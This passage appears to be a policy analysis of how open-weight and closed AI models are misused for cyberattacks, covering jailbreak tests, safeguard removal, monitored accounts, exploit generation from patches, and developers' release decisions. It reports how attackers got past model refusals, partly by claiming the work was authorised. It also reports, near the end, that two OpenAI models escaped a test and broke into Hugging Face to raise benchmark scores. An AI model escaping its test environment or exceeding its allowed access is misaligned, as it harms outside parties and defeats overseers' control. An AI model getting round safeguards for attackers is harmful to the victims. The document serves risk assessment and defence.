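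Fasano and colleagues tried to measure how much the safeguards on closed models prevent. They placed GLM-5.3 in simulated scenarios and tried three ways of overcoming its refusals, 50 times each. Vonk reports the results of the same attempts on Claude.

| What the tester could change | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude, through Anthropic's service |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 64% | Refused |
| How the model was run | 92% | The service does not allow it |
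| The weights | 100% | Nobody outside Anthropic has them |

Fasano and colleagues write that the attacks "did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models". As the table shows, only one of the three tests Claude's own refusals and filters. The other two require access to the weights, which Claude's users don't have. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, since the attack fails either way, but it matters for judging how well Anthropic trains its models. Someone who stole Claude's weights would not have the filters to contend with, and could probably remove the refusals about as easily as GLM-5.3's.

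Fifty refusals in the remaining test would not rule out an occasional success, because an attack that works 6 per cent of the time will fail 50 times in a row in about one experiment out of 22. The attempts also used what Fasano and colleagues call "simple techniques".

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results. GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, Anthropic does not publish its own weights, and Fasano and colleagues end by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk thinks this can be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". He also objects that Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" and leave out Z.ai's two-week delay, though he accepts that both accounts can be true. The exact figures deserve some caution until someone without a commercial interest repeats the tests on both companies' models. The direction of the result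 is more certain, since two government institutes and a nonprofit had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to stop offensive cyber tasks.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Much of this difference would disappear if developers could build safeguards that stayed in place after release. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They acknowledge that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so researchers can at most hope to make removing them too burdensome to be worth doing.

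One approach is to train a finished model so that its refusals resist later changes, but progress has been poor. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given in late 2025, Casper said that the best of these techniques usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. A step is one small adjustment to the weights, and ordinary training runs involve many thousands of them. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

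Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than teaching a model to withhold it, because the model never acquires the knowledge. Casper and his collaborators tried this with biology and found the resulting model about ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by earlier methods. He calls the work a proof of concept. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective when it tried a version of it on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and his colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a lot, and they complain that developers seldom publish enough of them for a proper comparison.

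Nobody has shown that filtering training data can work for hacking. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question because offensive and defensive skills overlap so much. A developer can remove specialised text on dangerous viruses and still sell a good general assistant. But readers can learn both how to attack a web browser and how to repair it from a document that explains one of its flaws, and programming is a large part of what customers want from these models. Z.ai also deliberately gave GLM-5.3 practice at finding flaws, and filtering documents would do little about an ability that the developer then trains into the model.

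A more radical idea is to publish only part of a model. A language model processes text through a long series of layers, and a developer could release most of them while running the rest on its own computers. Nobody could then use the complete model without the developer's cooperation. Casper says such split releases still have to become secure, efficient and competitive. They would also lack much of what attracts people to open weights. A hospital that depends on the developer for the missing layers, for example, could suddenly lose access to the model.

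### Attackers who got past closed safeguards

Closed models vary in how well they resist misuse, so Claude's result in one test can't be generalized to the others. The Next Web reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many different harmful requests, in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Developers of closed models can at least repair their safeguards. Anthropic runs a programme for outside researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. But a developer can only repair a weakness it knows about,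 and criminals who find a jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret. If they do, the developer can't repair it until monitoring detects what they are doing.

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group got past Claude's safeguards and tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

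Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the company's safeguards as "generally effective", but they did not prevent this campaign. According to The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group*, the group gained confirmed access to high-value targets, and Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025.

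Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic also updated its detection systems to flag similar activity and added new classifiers, programs that sort requests by type. The public learned of the campaign in mid-November, two months after Anthropic detected it, so any organisation that Anthropic had not contacted went those two months without a warning.

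The value of catching an intruder depends on how long the intruder had already been at work, which the date of detection alone doesn't show. A warning on the second day might save a company's files, but after several weeks the company might only learn what it had lost. Providers could make published cases like this one much more useful by always giving the dates of the first misuse, the detection and the first warning to a victim.

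Anthropic is also the main source for what happened, since it holds the logs. It has reason to present its monitoring as effective and its model as capable. But it also voluntarily disclosed that spies had used its product to break into important targets, which is bad publicity.

If the group had used a private copy of an open-weight model, there would have been no accounts to ban and no provider to warn the victims. In September 2025 it may have accepted the risk of using Claude because no model it could download was as good. That reason is weaker now, because on Epoch AI's combined cyber index GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of early 2026, which are newer than anything the group could have used. A state with its own data centre could probably now attempt a similar campaign without a provider's knowledge.

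Misuse of Claude has continued. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research kept by the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists 37 group labels under the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic's monitoring keeps finding people who misuse the model, but the count doesn't show what share of them it finds. Anthropic would have missed about four groups if it catches nine in ten, and 333 if it catches one in ten. More names in a later report could mean more misuse or better detection, and outsiders can't tell which.

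### What an attacker gives up by using a closed model

Refusals and monitoring are much stronger together than either is alone. Suppose that each attempt to get past a model's refusals succeeds with probability s, and that after each failure the provider notices and closes the account with probability d. The chance that an attacker gets through before losing the account is

P = s / (s + (1 − s)d).

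Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to get past a closed model's refusals has a 2 per cent chance of success, and that the provider closes an account when it notices a failed attempt. If the provider notices one failure in ten, the attacker succeeds on only 17 per cent of accounts. If it notices one in a hundred, the attacker succeeds on 67 per cent. No provider monitors a private copy, so its owner can keep trying and will eventually succeed if each attempt has any chance of working. Even excellent refusal training therefore only delays the owner of a private copy.

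If each account has a 17 per cent chance of success, an attacker needs about six accounts on average. If each takes a day and $50 to set up, the attacker would need six days and $300. That would deter many curious teenagers but hardly any ransomware groups. The formula also assumes that neither side learns from earlier attempts. In practice, attackers improve with each attempt, while the provider can fix the weaknesses they find, and either side could move faster.

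A well-guarded closed model often prevents misuse by casual users. A criminal group with some money faces a delay, then risks discovery for as long as it uses the service. A state-backed group can tolerate both the delay and the risk. By monitoring such a group, the provider may detect it late, issue some warnings and record its methods. Saxe values these records highly, but they are less useful to organisations the group has already attacked.

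Developers can also withdraw their own closed models, but not models released by others. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 just after the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was weaker than either, but an attacker who had lost access to them could use it instead if a weaker model was enough.

All of this protection depends on attackers wanting an ability that no open-weight model has, because then they must accept the provider's monitoring or do without. Once somebody publishes weights good enough for the job, the attackers with the most to hide can switch to those. Others will stay because they can't afford the hardware or are careless, and the provider will probably keep catching them.

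## Whether cheaper tools have led to more attacks or better defence

By the autumn of 2026, attackers who wanted to avoid a provider's monitoring could choose from several capable open-weight models. Evidence about what followed comes from controlled experiments, confirmed incidents and trends. In a controlled experiment, researchers set a model a task and record the result and the cost, but there is no real victim. A confirmed incident has a real victim, though investigators often can't tell which model the attacker used or how far the attack would have got without it. Trends, such as a rise in the number of attacks, cover many more cases, but researchers can only infer their causes.

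### GLM-5.3 against Firefox and Chrome

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive it. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take so much time and expertise that few attackers tried.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for a hacker with little skill. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each version came out. Developing each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, with the fastest taking 12.

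The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or about $17,000 for each of six versions. That total includes building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. But most of the money went on preparation that can be reused. Firefox now ships updates every week, so a criminal who had already paid for the preparation could attack every version for a year for about $52,000, provided the model kept succeeding.

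The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second flaw, which nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. They expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder.

Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the same model succeeded against Firefox six times on a similar budget, so it would be a mistake to generalise from Firefox to all software.

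Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These results can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Epoch AI counted browser versions, which can contain several fixes, while Anthropic counted individual fixes, and the attacks had different goals. GLM-5.3 mainly changed who could get such a model, since Mythos was available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's public models could also build some of the attacks, but Anthropic tested them with their safeguards off.

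Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through commercial services, including Z.ai's own, rather than running a private copy. None of the services refused or intervened. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. A provider that doesn't look closely at such requests may protect the public little more than if users ran the model themselves.

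Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Anthropic notes that a real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Investigators would have to establish how often people manage all of that with an open-weight model.

### Confirmed attacks with open-weight models

*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the strongest confirmed case. In August and September 2026, a Chinese-speaking group attacked at least 19 organisations with Cairn, a free program that lets an AI model carry out a penetration test with little supervision. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2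 ran 13 of the group's 25 operations and two versions of DeepSeek's V4 ran the other 12. The group gained access or took data at 10 of the organisations, often after typing little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. At an American teachers' union, it reached more than a million member records.

Unit 42 thinks the models increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. The weaknesses were familiar, such as weak passwords and old, publicly known flaws, and a competent person could have exploited them. But Unit 42 believes one operator or a small team attempted all 19 break-ins within two weeks, which would have been very hard by hand. The group did some of the work itself; for one target, somebody had collected network addresses and shared passwords beforehand.

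Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused, because the attackers told them the work was authorised. The same claim has worked on closed models. Uren describes a lone hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which together flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6 would now work just as well. Both kinds of model seem to have been capable enough for break-ins at poorly protected organisations. Publishing the weights has more effect on what the attacker pays and whether anyone can close the attacker's account.

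Attackers can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. In May 2026 a hacker based in Zhuhai, China, had DeepSeek look for vulnerable systems and attack them without human help. Unit 42 found that the requests went through DeepSeek's own service, which gave the company a chance to notice them. OpenAI had already disabled an account that it linked to the same campaign.

All of DeepSeek's autonomous attacks failed because the targets' settings happened to block them. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. DeepSeek helped choose targets, and Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes. DeepSeek also accidentally put the hacker's tools, target lists and logs on the open internet, which is how Unit 42 learned of the campaign.

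TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has obtained scripts and logs from groups linked to the Chinese government. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* gives these examples:

| Group | Model | What the group used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | Writing code to exploit flaws |
| Huapi | A Chinese model, probably DeepSeek | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email system |
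| Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Collecting 1,000 internet addresses and mapping a company's domains |
| Slime22 | Claude Code (closed) | Moving around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems |

TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says hackers want Western models too but have to work harder to get past their safeguards. DeepSeek is cheap to run and has weak safeguards. The researchers had yet to record an attack with Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, and believe it costs too much for hackers to run. That supports the argument that equipment limits who benefits from the largest models. The examples show that state-linked groups use open-weight models, but not which of these attacks would have failed without one.

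### Malicious software and its variants

There is much less evidence that open-weight models help attackers to produce or vary malware. VoidLink, the most impressive AI-made malware of early 2026, was written with a commercial product. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) traces it to one developer who used the paid version of TRAE, a programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, to produce more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. Check Point at first thought a team had built VoidLink over several months. The developer already knew a great deal about security and planned the project carefully, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

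Check Point found that many people on criminal forums were experimenting with private copies of open-weight models, but few were getting much use out of them. Forum users estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive".

Flashpoint, another security company, gives a more alarming account. It reports that in the first half of 2026 criminals were systematically building models without safeguards, or getting around the safeguards of commercial ones, and using them to speed up malware development. Both companies sell protection against such threats, so Check Point's finding, which runs against its commercial interest, is more persuasive. Check Point also quotes the criminals' own complaints. But it was describing January and February. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and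 the complaints about older models may no longer apply.

Some supposedly independent criminal models rely partly on closed models. Google Cloud found that one such service, Xanthorox, used jailbroken access to commercial models. Google also describes experimental malware, HONESTCUE, that obtains new code from Gemini, Google's own closed model. Google can cut off malware that depends on its service, which nobody could do if the malware got its code from a private copy of an open-weight model.

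The most relevant case for variants is SilkParasite, a spy group that targets governments in Central Asia. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report on the group by Bitdefender, the security company that named it. The group used seven families of remote-access malware, five of them previously undocumented. Two are written in different programming languages but have the same overall design, and Bitdefender suspects that the group had AI build both from one specification. Such variation would defeat fingerprint lists and make it harder for investigators to link two break-ins to the same group.

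Bitdefender says the resemblance is not conclusive, and it has not tied the malware to any particular model. Seven families also fall far short of a new variant for every victim. None of these cases confirms that open-weight models will flood defenders with variants, so that fear is still based mainly on what the models can do and what they cost.

### Why rising numbers are hard to interpret

TeamT5 reports that state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. The count could also have risen because governments ordered more spying or because researchers got better at detecting attacks. Attributing the increase to open weights would require comparing these groups with similar ones that used only closed models or no AI, and TeamT5 could not always identify which model a group had used.

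Figures for Cairn have a similar weakness. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reported that at least three groups had used the program for lasting access to networks and financial theft. Cairn needs a model to direct it, but the number of victims does not show whether that model was open or closed.

Unit 42 has seen attacks speed up. In April 2026 it estimated that attackers would have capabilities like those of Mythos within a year, and five months later it was seeing "early waves", one of its executives told CyberScoop. One attacker had exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses at a single company in less than ten hours. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which AI agents did work that would normally take human operators around two weeks. The attacker claimed during negotiations to have used "frontier AI models",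 but had reason to exaggerate, and "frontier" could refer to either open or closed models.

The number of published reports can be a misleading measure of how much attackers use AI. Unit 42 published three studies of AI-assisted campaigns between 15 October and 12 November. Attackers may have been using AI more, but researchers had also learned to look for it.

### The flaws of October 2026

The wave of disclosures in October 2026 included critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and in the code-hosting platform GitLab. Some people called the month "Black October", and Lambert describes it as when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. Unit 42 listed the two PHP flaws among its high-profile threats and was still updating its advice on 29 October.

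The PHP flaws were disclosed less than two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing doesn't show which models, if any, found them, and the disclosures don't show that anyone exploited them. Counting the flaws as harm from open weights would require evidence that an attacker used an open-weight model to find or exploit them. Once a fix is public, people with a model like GLM-5.3 can study it, so website owners have a reason to install it quickly.

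Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber incident responders were under strain, and comments that this looks like the system working. He may be right, but strain is evidence of a heavy workload and doesn't show how many attacks responders prevented.

He also mentions a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, in which hackers were suspected of stealing billions. He warns that the cryptocurrency industry has such a long history of hacks that it is a poor place to look for new harm from software flaws. Losses from cybercrime could rise steeply that month for reasons unrelated to open weights.

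### What defenders have gained

The largest published defensive result comes from a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos. Defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 flaws, far more than users of open-weight models have reported in these cases. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Anthropic gave well-resourced organisations a stronger model and months to use it. Z.ai also gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios reported, but they had only about two weeks before the weights came out.

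Open-weight models have also produced some defensive results. GLM-5.3 found the unpublished Firefox flaw that Mozilla then fixed, although it was building an attack at the time. Uren cites the researchers Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl as examples of people getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models, even when those models are weaker than the best closed ones. Cisco has released Antares, a group of open-weight models designed to search code for flaws, according to The Next Web.

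Supporters of open weights most often cite the July 2026 attack in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the models were looking for information to improve their scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, and that OpenAI said the attack compromised no customer data.

In The Batch, Andrew Ng uses this case to argue that open models make defence easier and so increase safety. Agents from a developer of closed models carried out the attack, with tens of thousands of automated actions. An open-weight model, GLM-5.2, analysed the logs after a commercial model had refused. Because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the company did not have to send logs, attack data or stolen credentials to anyone else.

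His point about confidential data is the strongest part of the argument. A closed developer can vet companies and relax its filters for them, but they still have to send it their logs. OpenAI's own models carried out the attack, so sending the logs to OpenAI would have been awkward. The origin of the attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a closed developer can lose control of a model during testing. An open-weight developer also tests its models and could have the same accident. Nobody disputes that GLM-5.2 is useful to defenders, but the same model directed more than half of the Cairn operations a few weeks later.

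Some accounts credit GLM-5.2 with more than Ng does. According to the headline of Shen (2026), *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, the model contained the attack, whereas Ng describes it as helping people to understand and respond to what had happened. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. Hugging Face employs specialists who know how to run a large model and interpret its output, and most organisations don't. Estimating the benefit would require measuring how much sooner a typical victim recovers with a local model than with the alternatives, and one well-staffed AI company is a poor sample.

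### Why fixes have to reach users sooner

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from a Washington think tank, notes that attackers have historically had significant structural advantages in cyberspace. The patch gap is one of them, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix is on people's machines, and publishing the fix tells attackers where the flaw was. If G is the patch gap in days and a is the number of days an attacker needs to turn the fix into a working attack, then users are exposed for

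E = max(0, G − a) days.

When a specialist needed three weeks to build an attack and the fix arrived in one, users were not exposed. GLM-5.3 needed two days or less. If the fix takes seven days to arrive and the attack takes two to build, users are exposed for five days. Delivering the fix in three and a half days would cut that exposure to a day and a half, a reduction of 70 per cent. Finding the flaw a month earlier would not change the exposure.

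Finding more flaws can increase exposure for a time. Suppose that attackers have a 2 per cent chance each year of discovering a particular hidden flaw, and that they would then exploit it for 100 days before anyone noticed. If the flaw is left alone, the expected exposure is two days a year. Publishing a fix adds five days of exposure at once, assuming that attackers exploit every published fix, so the repair takes two and a half years to make up for the exposure it causes. If better models raise the attackers' chance of finding the flaw to 20 per cent, the expected exposure without a fix rises to 20 days a year, and the repair makes up for its own exposure within three months. The case for repairing old flaws quickly therefore grows stronger as attackers' models improve.

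An organisation that installs fixes 90 days late fares differently, because each published fix exposes it for 88 days. Even with the higher chance of discovery, it would wait more than four years to benefit from the repair. A rush of fixes therefore helps people whose browsers update automatically but can hurt a hospital that cannot easily restart its machines. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software would increase over the following months.

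Ament and colleagues want developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to general release faster, and avoid repairing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private is difficult for open-source projects whose volunteers work in public. It also stops helping once the update ships, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one, as Mythos did with Windows, and from then on only faster installation shortens the time users are exposed.

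### How much to infer from silence

Lambert observed in early October, just over a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, that little had visibly changed. The Cairn case suggests that evidence can take longer to appear. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, the attackers used it in August and September, and Unit 42's report came out on 12 November, about five months after the release. With the same delay, any similar report on GLM-5.3 would come out in late January 2027.

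One case is too few to give a reliable average, but it allows a rough calculation. Suppose that serious misuse begins on the day of release and takes five months on average to become public, with the same chance of exposure each month. The probability that it is still not public after t months is e^(−t/5), which is 82 per cent after one month. Someone who initially put the chance of serious misuse at 50 per cent should therefore lower it only to 45 per cent after one month with no reported misuse, and to about 8 per cent after a year.

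Several of the known cases were also discovered because attackers made mistakes. DeepSeek exposed its user's files, VoidLink's developer left working documents where others could find them, and Uren's lone hacker edited his own CV on a server he was using for attacks. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record. Closed services provide a second source of evidence. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, but nobody can compile such a list for private copies of open models.

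If attackers had shut down hospitals or power grids in several countries, everyone would have known within hours, whichever model they had used. No such event had happened by early October, which counts against the most dramatic predictions. Theft and espionage can go unnoticed for months, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that they did not happen.

A future absence of reported attacks can be more informative if forecasters write down in advance what they expect. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published with the Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI might happen.

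## How developers have decided whether to publish weights

Developers have had to decide whether to publish each new model's weights before anyone knew how much harm earlier models had done. Since August 2025, several have publicly explained their decisions, but some have given outsiders much more evidence to check than others.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In March 2025 OpenAI announced its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In July it postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, then published gpt-oss in August (heise online, *OpenAI publishes new open models*).

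Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied what a determined attacker could make of the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of the risk from a model that other people can retrain. They instead examined whether gpt-oss was more capable in biology or cybersecurity than existing models, and how much, and how easily, someone could improve it after release.

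Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with AI expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Fasano and colleagues later removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for only $4,400, so OpenAI was testing for much more than the loss of refusals.

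In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The altered model scored slightly higher on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3, a closed OpenAI model, did at least as well on every test. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

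Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. That many attempts might be feasible in private but would probably deter attackers on a live network.

These results supported the release because they implied that gpt-oss was below "High", which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as the level at which a model significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below High, and gpt-oss did no better than o3 at cyber tasks, even after hostile training.

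That is an argument about absolute capability. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology, where gpt-oss performed about as well as they did or slightly better. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared it only with o3. The study is therefore good evidence that gpt-oss was not very capable at hacking in 2025, but it did not measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking tools people could already download. Wallace and colleagues still judged the overall marginal risk to be small, but warned that a series of small steps could eventually reach a dangerous level.

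METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. It counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. In the latter, METR had asked how OpenAI decides that a model is High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders could examine how it had measured the model but not the thresholds it had used.

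METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It could suggest only what OpenAI could do within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. In Transformer, Özcan and colleagues complained that OpenAI had made the decision without external oversight. METR improved the tests, but the complaint is fair because nobody outside the company had a say in the decision.

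### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so its decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was who could use it. It said it would not make the model generally available because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

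Outsiders could check more about Claude Mythos Preview than is usual for a model that is not on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), AISI independently confirmed that the model had completed a simulated takeover of a whole network. For flaws not yet repaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a text. Once the company reveals the details of a flaw, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April.

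This does not prove that the restriction was necessary. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models. But that work required skilled staff, whereas the models could find thousands of flaws with little human guidance.

The restriction was also short. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards, alongside Mythos 5 for vetted users (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Its announcements don't establish whether the safeguards were almost finished on 2 June or Anthropic had lowered its requirements.

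Anthropic and OpenAI have since made trusted access a regular part of their business. In October Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers. Those who qualify get more powerful abilities and fewer blocked requests. OpenAI has a separate cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive and more capable in June.

Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, because the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's framework. The pause applied to work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and OpenAI continued testing the model under closer monitoring.

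On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would release Astra broadly but let only a limited group use its full cyber abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, connects the company's caution with the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier.

### Kimi K3 and the government test

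Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary results on 23 July, so the public had a government assessment before the weights. With GLM-5.2, the weights came out first, and CAISI had finished its assessment 22 days later.

The results could support either publishing or withholding the weights. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models, which would reassure someone who cared only about the distance from the frontier. But it was ahead of GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. These are reasons for concern if the question is what attackers could newly download.

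Moonshot published the weights, though the institutes had taken no position on whether it should, and nothing in their assessment suggests that Moonshot made the release conditional on it. Four days' notice was useful to a security team deciding what to prepare for, but much too short for most organisations to fix anything.

### What Z.ai's delay changed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the model card, the company says the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner is not an independent observer, since Concordia AI has worked with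 Z.ai on a framework for release decisions, but nobody seems to have pointed to an earlier example.

Z.ai gave security partners early access and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. Ordinary users could already pay for the model, but Z.ai withheld the most sensitive cyber functions from them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month.

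According to Blanco, Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days earlier than planned, so its precautionary delay lasted 11 days. Moonshot had planned a gap of the same length between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights as part of its ordinary schedule.

The delay does not seem to have made the model less capable. The cyber scores in the model card match those in the announcement, and Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured a similar score on ExploitBench. Altered versions without the stronger safeguards appeared within days of publication. The model card details how Z.ai ran the capability tests but includes no safety test results, so outsiders cannot tell what the company learned in those 11 days or whether any result would have led it to keep the weights private.

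Defenders gained some time, but they had many flaws to fix. Blanco reports that on 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws in open-source software, of which it had disclosed only 53. The other 98 per cent were still under embargo, with the details kept secret while maintainers worked on repairs. Some may already have had a fix. But if none of the 1,097 most serious flaws had been repaired when Z.ai announced the model, maintainers would have needed to fix about 100 a day to finish before the weights came out. Axios reports that Z.ai says its GLM models found these flaws, so other people with the weights could presumably find many of them too.

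The licence also requires any company whose group has annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. The rule affects the largest cloud companies, which already have staff to monitor their customers, but exempts small hosts, where criminals are more likely to go unnoticed. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that people had downloaded nearly five times as often by 2 September.

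### Meta's two models

Meta used to be the best-known American company publishing its most capable models. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) criticised it for hesitating after it delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model. Meta was still undecided a year later, when *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2 September 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

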